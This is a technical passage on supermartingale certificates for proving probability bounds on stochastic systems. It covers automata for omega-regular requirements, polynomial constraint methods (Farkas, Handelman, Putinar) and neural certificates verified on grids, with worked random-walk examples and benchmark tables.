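This $\varepsilon$ is about $2\times10^{-44}$. It is positive, so the proof is valid, but ordinary computer arithmetic rounds $1-e^{-100}$ to 1. The function $V_1(x)=0.98^x$ also works and gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.000027. With this function, the rule shows that the gambler spends at most about 14,000 steps on average in *climbing* before leaving $I$. With the original function, the bound would be about $5\times10^{43}$ steps.

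### Upper bounds from the negated requirement

The rule gives only lower bounds. To bound the probability of $\varphi$ from above, we certify a lower bound for its negation. If $\neg\varphi$ holds with probability at least $q$, then $\varphi$ holds with probability at most $1-q$. For an LTL formula, we negate the formula and build a new automaton. The method works for every omega-regular property because its negation is also omega-regular.

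For the gambler, the automaton can keep its states and transitions. She fails if the automaton is in *climbing* or *ruined* infinitely often, so the new pair is $(Q,\{\textit{climbing},\textit{ruined}\})$. Now *above* is the only state where $V_1$ has to fall. Choose a cut-off $y$, and let the new region contain every *ruined* state together with all other states where $x<y$. The function

$$V_0(x,q)=\frac{1-(49/51)^{x-9}}{1-(49/51)^{y-9}}\quad\text{for } x\ge10 \text{ outside } \textit{ruined}$$

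is the probability of reaching $y$ before 9, and we set it to 0 in all other states. For $V_1$ we take $y-x$ up to the cut-off, and 0 beyond it and in *ruined*. It falls by 0.02 per step in *above*.

The region in the printed example omits the *ruined* states at or above $y$. A gambler who has dropped below 10 can still climb to these states, where $V_0$ is 0, but the rule requires $V_0$ to be at least 1 outside the region. Adding all *ruined* states to the region fixes the certificate and leaves the bound unchanged.

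The certificate proves that she fails with probability at least $1-V_0$, so $V_0$ itself is an upper bound on her chance of success. From a start at 50, the paper reports these intervals:

| Cut-off $y$ | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The true value is 0.806. The upper bound is slightly higher because it counts every walk that reaches $y$ as a success, though a few later fall below 10. Raising $y$ makes such falls rarer. The lower bound does not depend on $y$.

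An engineer can also use an upper bound to decide whether to keep working on the lower bound. If a requirement must hold with probability at least 0.9 and the upper bound is 0.81, a better certificate cannot help, and the system itself has to change.

### Limit-deterministic Büchi supermartingales

In 2025, Henzinger and colleagues covered the same class of requirements with a different automaton. Their certificate, the limit-deterministic Büchi supermartingale, is named after this automaton, which can make choices only before it enters its final, deterministic part. An accepted run must visit the automaton's accepting states infinitely often, so recurrence is the only endless behaviour the certificate has to establish.

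Both 2025 papers present their certificate as the first for quantitative omega-regular requirements. They appeared in the same conference proceedings, so neither was published first. Their claims apply only to certificates of this form. Dimitrova, Ferrer Fioriti, Hermanns and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic CTL*, had already treated probability bounds on infinite-state systems in a logic that allows LTL formulas inside nested probability operators. They gave a deductive proof system and used martingales to show that it is sound.

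The certificate of Henzinger and colleagues works on the product of the system and the automaton. It needs a region with two properties:

- The region contains all initial states and no rejecting states, and a run leaves it with probability at most $1-p$. (A state is rejecting if the automaton can no longer reach an accepting state from it.)
- With probability 1, a run visits accepting states infinitely often or eventually leaves the region.

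Together these show, by the same combination step as before, that the run visits accepting states infinitely often with probability at least $p$. A stochastic-invariant function $V_0$ is enough to bound the probability of leaving the region, and the recurrence rule is enough to handle the runs that stay. The recurrence rule requires a non-negative function $V_1$ that decreases by at least $\varepsilon$ in expectation at every non-accepting state in the region and may increase by a bounded amount at accepting ones.

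Their running example is a walk on the real line that starts between 2 and 3. Each step is uniformly distributed between $-2$ and 1, so the walk moves left by 0.5 on average. If it passes 100, it stops there. The requirement is $\mathsf{GF}(x\le0)$, and its automaton has two states and no choices. It moves to the accepting state whenever it reads $x\le0$ and to the other state when it reads $x>0$.

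We can write down a certificate by hand. Let the region be $x\le100$, with the automaton in either state, and take

$$V_0(x)=e^{1.5(x-100)}.$$

One step multiplies this function by 0.985 in expectation, and the function exceeds 1 beyond 100. $V_1$ is $\max(0,x+2)$, plus 1 whenever the automaton is in its non-accepting state. While the walk is positive and the automaton is in that state, $V_1$ falls by 0.5 per step. The extra 1 ensures that $V_1$ also falls by at least 0.5 on the step when the automaton moves to an accepting state, just after the walk has passed 0. From an accepting state, $V_1$ rises by at most 0.5.

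The walk therefore meets the requirement with probability at least $1-e^{-145.5}$, which differs from 1 by less than $10^{-63}$. A rule for probability 1 cannot prove anything about this requirement from the given start, because the walk has a tiny chance of passing 100.

### Choosing between the two automata

In 2024, Abate and colleagues chose deterministic Streett automata because standard martingale theory does not cover the nondeterministic choices that can arise in a Büchi automaton. Their approach requires one function for each Streett pair, in addition to $V_0$.

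With a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, $V_0$ and one recurrence function are enough for any omega-regular requirement. The controller has to make the automaton's choices, but an engineer who must compute a controller anyway can treat these choices as additional actions.

The gambler's requirement shows how much the choices can matter. A Büchi automaton for it waits while $x$ is at least 10. At some moment when $x\ge100$, it commits to the claim that $x$ will never again be below 100, and rejects the run if this proves false. Suppose it commits when the walk first reaches a level $c$. From a start at 50, the product then accepts with these probabilities:

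| Commitment level $c$ | Probability that the product accepts |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.032 |
| 200 | 0.792 |
| 300 | 0.806 |

The Streett automaton gives 0.806 without any such decision, but it makes $V_1$ harder to find. $V_1$ has to fall while the walk is in *climbing*, and it must not rise anywhere in *above*, where $x$ has no upper limit. On the region used earlier, no $V_1$ made of one straight line per automaton state can meet both conditions. The line for *above* must be constant, because it can never become negative or rise in expectation, and the line for *climbing* must slope downwards as $x$ grows. $V_1$ would then have to rise when the walk slips from 100 back to 98, where it is not allowed to.

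With the Büchi automaton, a linear function is enough for $V_1$. Before the automaton commits, we can take $V_1=c+1-x$, which falls by 0.02 per step until the walk reaches $c$. After the commitment, every state in the region is accepting, so we set $V_1$ to 0. The difficulty is now in finding $V_0$, which must bound both the probability of dropping below 10 before the commitment and the probability of dropping below 100 after it.

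## Computing a certificate by solving polynomial constraints

We found most of the certificates so far by hand. A computer can search for them if the engineer fixes a template for each function, such as a polynomial of degree 2, and leaves the coefficients open. The method has five steps:

1. Choose a template for each function and, unless the region is already known, for the region too.
2. Write each post-expectation as a formula in the state and the unknown coefficients.
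3. Write each condition of the proof rule as an inequality that must hold at every state of some region.
4. Replace each of these inequalities with finitely many equations and inequalities that no longer mention the state.
5. Give the result to a solver, which looks for suitable coefficients.

The fourth step is the hard one, because no solver can check infinitely many states one at a time. In the early 2000s, control engineers and program analysts developed methods for carrying out this step for systems without noise, and the same methods work for stochastic systems.

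### Post-expectations from moments

Take the upward-drifting random walk and the template $V(x)=c_0+c_1x+c_2x^2$. The next state is $x+W$, where the step $W$ has mean 0.02 and mean square 1. Expanding the square gives

$$PV(x)=V(x)+0.02\,c_1+(1+0.04x)\,c_2.$$

The noise enters only through its moments, which are the expected values of $W$, $W^2$ and so on. This works whenever the system's update equation is a polynomial in the state and the noise, and the moments are known and finite. The noise can be continuous and unbounded. The result is again a polynomial in the state and is linear in the unknown coefficients.

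A piecewise function is harder, because the noise determines which piece applies next. The automaton that tracks the requirement does not cause this problem, even though the template has a separate polynomial for each automaton state. Since the automaton lags the system by one step, we know its next state before the noise acts.

### Farkas' lemma for linear constraints

Suppose that we want to bound how long the walk takes to reach 0 or 100 from a start between them. We look for a ranking function $V(x)=ax+b$ that is non-negative on $[0,100]$ and falls by at least 1 per step in expectation before the walk arrives. (We can demand a fall of exactly 1 because multiplying $V$ by a constant multiplies the fall too.) The expected change is $0.02a$ at every state, so the second condition is just $0.02a\le-1$. The first still ranges over infinitely many real numbers:

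$$\text{for all } x:\quad x\le100 \text{ and } -x\le0 \;\text{ imply }\; -ax\le b.$$

One way to prove such an implication is to multiply each premise by a non-negative number and add them up. With multipliers $z_1$ and $z_2$, the sum is $(z_1-z_2)\,x\le100z_1$. This proves the conclusion if

$$z_1-z_2=-a\quad\text{and}\quad 100z_1\le b.$$

The state $x$ no longer appears in the constraints. If at least one point satisfies the premises, Farkas' lemma guarantees that this method can prove every true implication between linear inequalities. Under this condition, $Ax\le b$ implies $c^{\mathsf T}x\le d$ exactly when some $z\ge0$ satisfies $A^{\mathsf T}z=c$ and $b^{\mathsf T}z\le d$.

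The remaining problem is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. Minimising $V(10)=10a+b$ gives $a=-50$, $b=5{,}000$, $z_1=50$ and $z_2=0$, so $V(x)=50(100-x)$. This is 50 times the ranking function we found by hand earlier, so it gives the same bound of 4,500 steps from a start at 10. The true average is about 1,180 steps, but no straight line gives a better bound, because the line must reach 5,000 at 0, where the walk has already stopped.

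If no point satisfies the premises, the implication holds trivially, and another choice of multipliers proves this by producing a contradiction such as $0\le-1$. Such cases are common in products with automata. In an example from Abate and colleagues' 2024 paper, the region for one automaton state ends at 0.9, but one transition from that state requires $x\ge1$. The transition can never happen, so its condition doesn't restrict the certificate.

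The constraints are no longer linear if the region is also unknown, because the multipliers $z$ then multiply unknown coefficients in the matrix $A$. In the 2024 paper, a benchmark with a given region took 0.09 seconds. Four others in which the solver also had to find the region took 1.2 to 29 seconds, but they differed in other ways too.

### Handelman's theorem for polynomials

A linear function can be used to prove that the walk does not stay between two limits forever, but not to bound the probability that it leaves at the top. Such a bound requires $V_0$ to be larger at the top than at the start. Because the walk drifts upwards, any linear function that slopes upwards increases in expectation, so it is not a supermartingale.

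A parabola can do it. Suppose the walk starts at 10, stops at 0, and has 0 as its goal. Let the region be $\{0,\dots,25\}$, and take

$$V_0(x)=\frac{c}{52}\,x\,(52-x)\ \text{ on the region},\qquad V_0(x)=1\ \text{ from 26 upwards},\qquad c=0.07671.$$

Between 1 and 24, the expected decrease in $V_0$ is $0.04\,c\,(x-1)/52$, which is never negative. At 25, the walk can leave the region, so the condition is $0.51+0.49\,V_0(24)\le V_0(25)$, which requires $c$ to be at least about 0.076709. With $V_1(x)=26-x$ as the ranking function, the walk reaches 0 with probability at least $1-V_0(10)=0.380$.

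The true probability is 0.670. Some of the gap comes from the region, on which even the best possible $V_0$ proves only 0.490, and the rest comes from the parabola's shape. A larger region would not help, because the condition at $x=1$ forces the parabola to peak at 26 or earlier.

A computer can't apply Farkas' lemma to the condition $V_0\ge0$, because $V_0$ isn't linear. But we can also multiply the premises by one another. On $[0,26]$, both $x$ and $26-x$ are non-negative, and

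$$x(52-x)=x(26-x)+26x,$$

which is a sum of products of non-negative quantities. By Handelman's theorem, every polynomial that is strictly positive on a bounded polyhedron with a non-empty interior is a sum of this kind, with non-negative numbers as coefficients, if we allow products of enough factors. (In one dimension, a bounded polyhedron is just an interval.) Once we have chosen the products, we compare the coefficients of each power of $x$ on both sides, and this again gives linear equations.

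Strict positivity cannot be weakened to non-negativity. For example, the polynomial $(x-13)^2$ is non-negative on $[0,26]$ but equals 0 at 13. Every product of the factors $x$ and $26-x$ is positive at 13, so no sum of these products with non-negative coefficients can equal $(x-13)^2$.

### Putinar's theorem and sums of squares

Since $(x-13)^2$ is a square, it is obviously never negative. Putinar's theorem makes use of such squares. Instead of multiplying the premises by one another, we multiply each by a polynomial that is itself a sum of squares. For example,

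$$x(26-x)=\frac{(26-x)^2}{26}\cdot x+\frac{x^2}{26}\cdot(26-x).$$

Suppose that polynomial inequalities $h_1\ge0,\dots,h_l\ge0$ define the region. If a polynomial $p$ is strictly positive there, then

$$p=\lambda_0+\lambda_1h_1+\dots+\lambda_lh_l$$

for some sums of squares $\lambda_0,\dots,\lambda_l$. The theorem requires the region to be bounded, and its description to make this evident, for instance by including a ball that contains the region. Unlike Handelman's theorem, it allows curved boundaries.

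To search for a sum of squares, we use a matrix. A polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when it equals $m^{\mathsf T}Qm$, where $m$ lists the monomials up to half its degree and $Q$ is positive semidefinite, which means that $v^{\mathsf T}Qv\ge0$ for every vector $v$. For $(x-13)^2$, we can take

$$m=\begin{pmatrix}1\\x\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q=\begin{pmatrix}169&-13\\-13&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Finding the best such matrix subject to linear equations is a semidefinite program, which is a convex problem.

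| Result | Region | What multiplies the premises | Problem to solve if the region is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farkas' lemma | Polyhedron; conclusion also linear | Non-negative numbers | Linear program |
| Handelman's theorem | Bounded polyhedron | Non-negative numbers and other premises | Linear program |
| Putinar's theorem | Bounded, with polynomial boundaries | Sums of squares | Semidefinite program |

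Any combination that the solver finds proves the inequality, even if the region is unbounded. We need Handelman's and Putinar's theorems only to guarantee that a combination exists. Neither theorem gives the required degree in advance, so engineers choose a degree and raise it if the search fails or the bound is too weak.

### Fast solvers and exact solvers

Semidefinite programming is fast. Mazouz and colleagues took 0.19 seconds to compute a reach-avoid certificate of degree 20 for a system with one variable. But the usual solvers work with floating-point numbers, so the equations hold only approximately and $Q$ may have a slightly negative eigenvalue. The solvers' output is strong evidence that a certificate exists but does not yet prove it.

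For the parabola, if we round $c$ down from 0.07671 to 0.0767, the condition at 25 fails by about 0.00006. If we round it up to 0.0768, every condition holds and the proven probability drops only from 0.3804 to 0.3797. In general, we can likewise solve for a slightly weaker bound, so that the inequalities hold with some room to spare, and round the solution to fractions. We then adjust $Q$ until the equations hold exactly and check in exact arithmetic that it is still positive semidefinite. Mazouz and colleagues argue that better solvers and methods for certifying their results have largely resolved concerns about numerical reliability.

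The alternative is a satisfiability solver for real arithmetic, such as Z3, which works with exact numbers throughout. It can also handle products of unknowns, so it can search for the region and the functions together. Its certificates have fractions as coefficients, such as 5/16 or 4747/128, so anyone can check them with exact arithmetic.

This exactness makes the solver slower. Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers built from polynomial inequalities, logical connectives, "for all" and "there exists". Nonlinear real arithmetic is undecidable, as Mazouz and colleagues call it, only if the statements may also contain functions such as the sine. In principle, we could therefore skip the fourth step and give the solver the original conditions, including "for all". Abate and colleagues note in the 2024 paper that this is feasible only for small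 problems. Removing "for all" first makes the problem much easier, but the solving time can still grow exponentially with the number of unknowns.

### Probability bounds for the random walk

Abate and colleagues (2025) used Handelman's theorem and Z3 to compute bounds for two requirements on the walk. The first is that a walk starting at 10 visits 0 infinitely often, which is the same as reaching 0 because the walk stops there. The second is that a walk starting at 50 reaches 100 before falling below 10.

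| Requirement | True probability | Degree | Lower bound | Upper bound | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathsf{GF}(x=0)$ | 0.670 | 2 | 0.380 | 0.671 | 8.64 |
| | | 3 | 0.545 | 0.671 | 9.87 |
| | | 4 | 0.601 | 0.671 | 24.02 |
| | | 5 | 0.621 | 0.671 | 88.17 |
| $(x\ge10)\,\mathsf{U}\,(x\ge100)$ | 0.828 | 2 | 0.610 | 1.000 | 4.68 |
| | | 3 | 0.709 | 0.974 | 7.39 |
| | | 4 | 0.776 | 0.908 | 12.15 |
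| | | 5 | 0.807 | 0.880 | 59.04 |

The 0.380 in the first row is the bound we obtained from the parabola. The upper bounds for the same requirement do not change with the degree because they come from an exponential template instead of a polynomial. This template gets within 0.001 of the exact probability because that probability is also an exponential. A polynomial of degree 5 takes ten times as long to compute as the parabola and is still 0.05 too low. An engineer who can guess the shape of the true probability therefore gains more from using a template of that shape than from raising the degree.

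Two further examples in the paper confirm this. Both use a fair walk that starts at 5, one between 0 and 6 and the other between 0 and 20, and what happens afterwards depends only on which end the walk reaches first. For a fair walk, the probability of reaching one end before the other is a linear function of the starting position. Accordingly, the solver found lower and upper bounds that agree to three decimals, in about 8 seconds each with degree 2. Both bounds are 0.166 for the first walk, where the exact value is 1/6, and 0.250 for the second, where it is 1/4.

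Abate and colleagues also simplified the search by fixing $V_0$ in advance for some automaton states. They set it to 0 for states from which the automaton is certain to accept and to 1 for states from which it is certain to reject, so the solver only has to find coefficients for the remaining states.

### Exponential bounds from straight lines

Henzinger and colleagues obtain exponential bounds from linear templates. Their safety function $V$ is a repulsing supermartingale of the kind that may be negative. Suppose it is at most $\eta<0$ at the start and, until it reaches 0, falls by at least $\varepsilon$ per step in expectation, with each change in an interval of length $M$. The probability that $V$ ever reaches 0 is then at most

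$$e^{8\eta\varepsilon/M^2}.$$

The proof shows that $e^{tV}$ is an ordinary safety certificate if $t=8\varepsilon/M^2$. By Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound on exponentials of bounded random quantities, $e^{tV}$ then does not rise in expectation. It is also non-negative, and at least 1 wherever $V\ge0$. The solver only has to find the linear function $V$.

For Henzinger and colleagues' walk on the real line, whose steps range from $-2$ to 1, the solver found $V(x)=\tfrac{5}{16}x-9$, with $\eta=-8$, $\varepsilon=5/32$ and $M=1$. This gives a failure probability of at most $e^{-10}\approx0.000045$, just enough to meet their target of a 0.9999 probability of not failing. We can check $M$ by hand. Since $V$ is linear, its largest and smallest changes occur at the two extreme steps, and these changes differ by $3\times5/16=15/16$, which is less than 1.

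They used a laptop to verify six requirements on this walk, all with linear templates and a target of 0.9999. Their software uses Farkas' lemma for linear templates and Putinar's theorem for higher degrees, then passes the result to the satisfiability solvers Z3 and MathSAT. In the table, $a$ stands for $x\le0$ and $b$ for $x\le100$.

| Requirement | Time (s) |
|---|---|
| $\mathsf{F}a$ | 0.35 |
| $b\,\mathsf{U}\,a$ | 6.13 |
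| $\mathsf{GF}a$ | 27.28 |
| $\mathsf{G}b\wedge\mathsf{F}a$ | 27.78 |
| $\mathsf{G}b$ | 28.60 |
| $\mathsf{F}a\wedge\mathsf{F}b$ | 172.28 |

The slowest search was for $\mathsf{F}a\wedge\mathsf{F}b$ and the fastest was for $\mathsf{F}a$, although the two formulas hold on exactly the same runs. Every run starts below 100, so $\mathsf{F}b$ is true from the beginning. The search for $\mathsf{F}a\wedge\mathsf{F}b$ still took almost 500 times as long. A larger automaton brings more unknown coefficients and more cases, so it helps to simplify the formula before starting the search.

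These experiments differ too much for their times to show which of the two 2025 methods is faster. Henzinger and colleagues only had to meet a target far below the true probability, while Abate and colleagues tried to get as close to the true probability as they could.

### The cost of more variables

In all the verification benchmarks in the two 2025 papers, the state is a single number plus the automaton's state. Even the simple drone has two numbers, its height and vertical speed. Henzinger and colleagues estimate that the number of constraints grows in proportion to $n^d$ for $n$ variables and templates of degree $d$, and the solver's time can grow much faster.

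Sum-of-squares methods can handle somewhat larger systems. The largest that Mazouz and colleagues verified in March 2026, the aircraft model and the three rooms, have three variables. Even with two variables, computation time rises quickly at higher degrees. On a two-dimensional linear system, a single polynomial of degree 10 took 1.1 seconds and proved a success probability of 0.56. Degree 14 took 2.1 seconds and proved 0.91, and degree 20 took 21 seconds and proved 0.96.

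The size of the matrix $Q$ explains much of this. It has one row for every monomial of degree at most half that of the polynomial, and the computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of rows.

| Variables | Rows for degree 6 | Rows for degree 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 13 |
| 2 | 10 | 91 |
| 3 | 20 | 455 |
| 10 | 286 | 646,646 |

With ten variables, computing a single polynomial of degree 6 might still be feasible, but computing one of degree 24 is infeasible. For systems with many variables, it can therefore take less computation to find a low-degree polynomial for each number of steps left than a single high-degree polynomial.

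## Training a neural-network certificate and verifying it

The polynomial methods need a system whose update equation is a polynomial. That excludes a pendulum, whose equation contains a sine, and most systems controlled by a neural network. A neural network is a function built in layers, each of which takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple fixed function to them, such as $\max(0,y)$. With enough neurons, a network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, so it can also serve as the certificate, without anyone having to guess the certificate's shape.

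A network with two inputs and three hidden layers of 128 neurons has 33,537 weights and biases, far too many for a solver like Z3 to treat as unknown coefficients. Researchers therefore train the network with ordinary machine learning, which does not guarantee that the resulting function is a certificate, and then use a second program to check it.

### The learner-verifier loop

The two programs take turns:

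1. The learner samples states and measures how badly the current network violates the conditions of the proof rule at each one.
2. It adjusts the weights by gradient descent to reduce these violations.
3. The verifier checks the conditions on the whole state space. If they all hold, the network is a certificate and the loop ends.
4. Otherwise, the verifier returns states where the check failed. The learner adds these counterexamples to its samples and trains again.

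The learner minimises a loss, a number that is zero when no sampled state violates a condition. A reach-avoid certificate must be at most 1 at the start, at least $\beta$ at unsafe states, and fall in expectation before the goal. With $y^+$ for $\max(0,y)$, a typical loss is

$$\max_{x\in S_0}\,(V(x)-1)^+\;+\;\max_{x\in S_U}\,(\beta-V(x))^+\;+\;\operatorname*{average}_{x\in S_D}\,\big(\widehat{PV}(x)-V(x)+m\big)^+.$$

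$S_0$, $S_U$ and $S_D$ are samples from the initial states, the unsafe states, and the states where $V$ must fall. $\widehat{PV}$ estimates the post-expectation by averaging over a few random draws of the noise. The number $m$ is included so that $V$ is trained to fall by more than the rule requires, because verification needs a margin.

A loss of zero does not prove that the conditions hold between the sampled states. If they fail on an interval 0.05 wide, 1,000 random states between 0 and 100 all miss it with probability 0.61. The estimate $\widehat{PV}$ may also be too low. The guarantee comes only from the verifier, so it does not depend on how the learner found the function. The function could be a value function from reinforcement learning. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* tests this idea on finite systems.

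In 2021, Abate and colleagues used neural networks to prove that programs end with probability 1. In 2022, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues used them to prove that controlled systems are stable, and then trained networks as reach-avoid supermartingales. In *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (2023, journal version 2026), Abate, Edwards and colleagues used the learner-verifier loop to bound the probability of reaching a set of states. Their learner trains networks built from $\max(0,y)$, and the loop outputs a probability bound once the verifier shows that no counterexample exists.

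The verifier is a satisfiability solver, which needs no grid but does not scale to large networks. The alternative, dividing the state space into cells and checking each one, allows larger networks but requires far more computation as the number of state variables grows.

### Checking a grid cell with a margin

A cell contains infinitely many states, but the verifier can cover them all by computing the post-expectation at the cell's centre and adding a margin. The margin depends on Lipschitz constants. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if moving its input by a distance $r$ changes its output by at most $Lr$.

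Let $\tau$, the mesh size, be the largest distance from the centre $\tilde x$ of a cell to any state in it. If we move from the centre to another state in the cell, the controller's action changes by at most $L_\pi\tau$. The state and action together therefore change by at most $(1+L_\pi)\tau$, so for the same noise the next state changes by at most $L_f(1+L_\pi)\tau$. The value of $V$ there changes by at most $\tau K$, where

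$$K=L_V\,L_f\,(1+L_\pi).$$

Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, check that

$$PV(\tilde x)\;<\;V_{\text{low}}-\tau K,$$

where $V_{\text{low}}$ is a proven lower bound on $V$ over the cell. For every state $x$ in the cell we then have $PV(x)\le PV(\tilde x)+\tau K<V_{\text{low}}\le V(x)$. There are finitely many cells, so the smallest gap among them provides the fixed $\varepsilon$ that the rule demands.

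In the earlier example, a walk on the real line takes steps uniformly distributed between $-2$ and 1. It starts between 2 and 3, and we want to prove that, with probability at least 99%, it reaches 0 or below before it reaches 100. The function $V(x)=e^{0.0475(x-3)}$, capped at 100, meets the conditions with $\beta=100$. It is steepest just below 100, where its slope is 4.75, so $K=4.75$. Near 0, $V$ falls by only 0.0196 per step in expectation. The margin must be smaller than this, so $\tau$ can be at most 0.0041, and covering the interval from 0 to 100 takes about 12,200 equal cells.

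If a cell fails, the verifier must determine whether smaller cells would help. Badings and colleagues call a failure a hard violation if $V$ breaks the original condition, without any margin, at the centre of the cell. The network is then not a certificate, so the learner has to change it. If there are no hard violations, the verifier splits the failed cells and checks only the new ones. The size of the violation indicates how small the new cells should be.

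### Bounding the network and its expected value

To find $V_{\text{low}}$, the verifier uses interval arithmetic, which passes intervals through the network in place of numbers. If $x$ lies between 1 and 1.2 and $y$ between 0.5 and 0.6, a neuron that computes $\max(0,2x-y)$ has an output between 1.4 and 1.9. Repeating this layer by layer gives a lower and an upper bound on the network's output. The bounds are correct but can be loose. For example, if two neurons both output $x$, their difference is always 0, but for $x$ between 0 and 1 interval arithmetic gives the range from $-1$ to 1. Smaller cells make the bounds tighter.

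The post-expectation of a network usually has no closed form, because the noise passes through every layer. The verifier therefore divides the noise values into cells as well. It multiplies each cell's probability by an upper bound on $V$ at the next state for noise in that cell, and adds the products to get an upper bound on $PV(\tilde x)$. This requires the noise to be bounded.

Too few noise cells can make the check fail. With three equal noise cells on the walk, the upper bound on $PV$ is larger than $V$, so no state grid is fine enough. With ten, the check succeeds, but it needs about 17,600 state cells instead of 12,200, and each state cell requires ten evaluations.

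The verifier also needs Lipschitz constants for the networks. Computing the smallest one exactly is intractable, so the verifier uses an upper bound, and every factor by which this is too large makes the cells smaller by the same factor. Badings and colleagues give a small example with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,4x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_2-x_1),\qquad \text{output}=h_1+2h_2.$$

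The simplest bound multiplies together one number from each layer. If $x_1$ changes by 1, then $h_1$ changes by up to 4 and $h_2$ by up to 1, a total of up to 5. The second layer at most doubles a change, so the bound is $5 \times 2 = 10$. This is higher than necessary because $x_1$ mainly affects $h_1$, which the second layer doesn't double.

Badings and colleagues therefore weight the neurons by their influence on the output. If a change in $h_1$ counts half as much as one in $h_2$, the first layer contributes $4/2+1=3$, and the bound drops to 6. They then write $\max(0,y)$ as the average of $y$ and $|y|$. The $y$ part is linear, so the two layers can be combined before taking absolute values. The effects of $x_1$ through $h_1$ and $h_2$ then partly cancel, leaving $4-2=2$. The bound for the $|y|$ part is still 6, so the average is 4. This is the exact constant here, because the output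 is $4x_1-x_2$ wherever $h_2$ is 0.

The calculation takes 0.2 seconds for the networks in the experiments. LipBaB, a program that searches for the exact Lipschitz constant, first returned a value 40% larger on average, and usually needed more than 100 seconds to improve on the calculation's value. Speed matters as well as accuracy because the loop recomputes these constants in every round.

### The cost of more dimensions

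A grid with 200 cells per axis has 40,000 cells in two dimensions, 8 million in three and 1.6 billion in four. Neustroev and colleagues start with the 40,000-cell grid for one of their two-dimensional systems, and each verification takes 21 seconds on average. At the same speed per cell, one verification in four dimensions would take almost ten days, and their loop needed about eleven verifications. Halving the mesh size everywhere multiplies the number of cells by 4 in two dimensions and by 16 in four.

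Splitting only the cells that fail avoids much of this work. But the number of cells still tends to grow exponentially with the dimension, so any reduction in the margin helps.

### Logarithmic certificates

A higher target probability requires a much larger margin because it raises $\beta$, which is 1,000,000 for a target of 99.9999%. The certificate's Lipschitz constant is at least $(\beta-1)/D$, where $D$ is the distance between the initial and unsafe states. The same constant sets the margin near the initial states, where $V$ is about 1 and can fall by only a fraction of its value.

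Badings and colleagues train the logarithm of the certificate instead. Their function $U$ must satisfy these conditions for some $\varepsilon>0$:

- $U(s)\le0$ at every initial state,
- $U(s)\ge\log\beta$ at every unsafe state,
- $\log P(e^U)(s)\le U(s)-\varepsilon$ at every state outside the goal where $U(s)<\log\beta$.

If $U$ meets these conditions, $e^U$ is a reach-avoid supermartingale, so the probability bound is the same as before. But $U$ only has to increase from 0 to $\log\beta$, which is 13.8 for a target of 99.9999%, and its Lipschitz constant can be as low as $(\log\beta)/D$.

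The grid check becomes

$$\log P(e^U)(\tilde x)\;<\;U_{\text{low}}-\tau K,$$

with $K$ now computed from the Lipschitz constant of $U$. To see why this suffices, consider another state in the same cell. For the same noise, $U$ at the next state is larger by at most $\tau K$, so $e^U$ is larger by a factor of at most $e^{\tau K}$. The margin is now a percentage of the certificate's value, so it is small where the certificate is small. An ordinary margin has the same absolute size everywhere.

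For the walk, we can take the straight line $U(x)=c\,(x-3)$ with $c=(\log\beta)/97$. The next table shows how many equal cells we need to verify the decrease condition when we check $e^U$ directly and when we check $U$, assuming we know the post-expectation exactly.

| Target probability | Cells for the ordinary certificate | Cells for its logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 12,200 | 208 |
| 99.99% | 1.5 million | 216 |
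| 99.9999% | 180 million | 224 |

The two columns compare different checks of the same certificate for the same walk. For the last target, letting the cells vary in size would reduce the ordinary count to about 12 million, still far more than 224.

Badings and colleagues compared their method with their own version of the earlier loop by Žikelić and colleagues. They ran each test with ten random seeds, allowed 30 minutes per run, and counted a test as failed if three or more runs timed out. The table gives the highest probability each method proved and the average time. The highest target they tried was 0.999999.

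| System | Variables | Earlier method | Logarithm and tighter Lipschitz bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 0.999 (699 s) | 0.999999 (42 s) |
| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | none | 0.999999 (175 s) |
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.8 (721 s) | 0.999999 (137 s) |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 0.8 (252 s) | 0.999999 (137 s) |
| Triple integrator | 3 | none at 0.9 or above | 0.999999 (454 s) |
| Planar robot | 3 | none | 0.9999 (400 s) |

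The logarithm accounts for most of the improvement. On the pendulum, the logarithm alone was enough to prove a probability bound of 0.999999 in 218 seconds, while the tighter Lipschitz bounds alone proved at most 0.9. But the best results on the harder linear layout and the planar robot required both. In a preliminary test with four variables, the method proved 0.9999 within 90 minutes for only five of the ten seeds.

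In these experiments, the learner adjusts both the controller and the certificate. The proven probabilities therefore apply to the controller that the loop returns, which may differ from the one the engineer supplied.

### Neural certificates in continuous time

In continuous time, the certificate's expected rate of change, given by the infinitesimal generator, must be negative. Neustroev and colleagues were the first to train and verify neural certificates for this setting. The generator contains first and second derivatives of $V$, so they use smooth activation functions instead of $\max(0,y)$, which has a kink. They write the derivatives as explicit formulas in the weights and treat the generator as a second network, so they can apply interval arithmetic to it too.

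This avoids two steps of the discrete-time check. The noise enters the generator only through its strength at each state, so the verifier doesn't have to divide the noise into cells. Since interval arithmetic bounds the generator over a whole cell, the verifier doesn't have to add a Lipschitz margin either. But the bounds on the generator are much looser than those on $V$ because they involve products of many terms. Cells therefore often fail at first, and the verifier splits each failed cell in half along every axis, up to a fixed number of times.

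To leave room for the looseness, the learner uses a stricter target than necessary. For a target probability of 0.9, it trains $V$ to be at least 40 at the unsafe states, which would correspond to a probability of 0.975. The verifier then computes the probability from its own bounds on $V$.

The tests used two systems with two variables each: a pendulum with a neural controller, and a pair of quantities whose noise is proportional to their size (a geometric Brownian motion). Each system had to have a probability of at least 0.9 of reaching the goal without failing, and then had to stay there.

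| System | Initial cells per axis | Average time per verification | Average number of verifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 400 | 14.9 s | 3.2 |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 200 | 21.1 s | 11.2 |

The grid covers a bounded set, and the paper does not count the set's whole edge as unsafe, so the 0.9 strictly applies only if the system stays inside the set.

### Building the conditions into training

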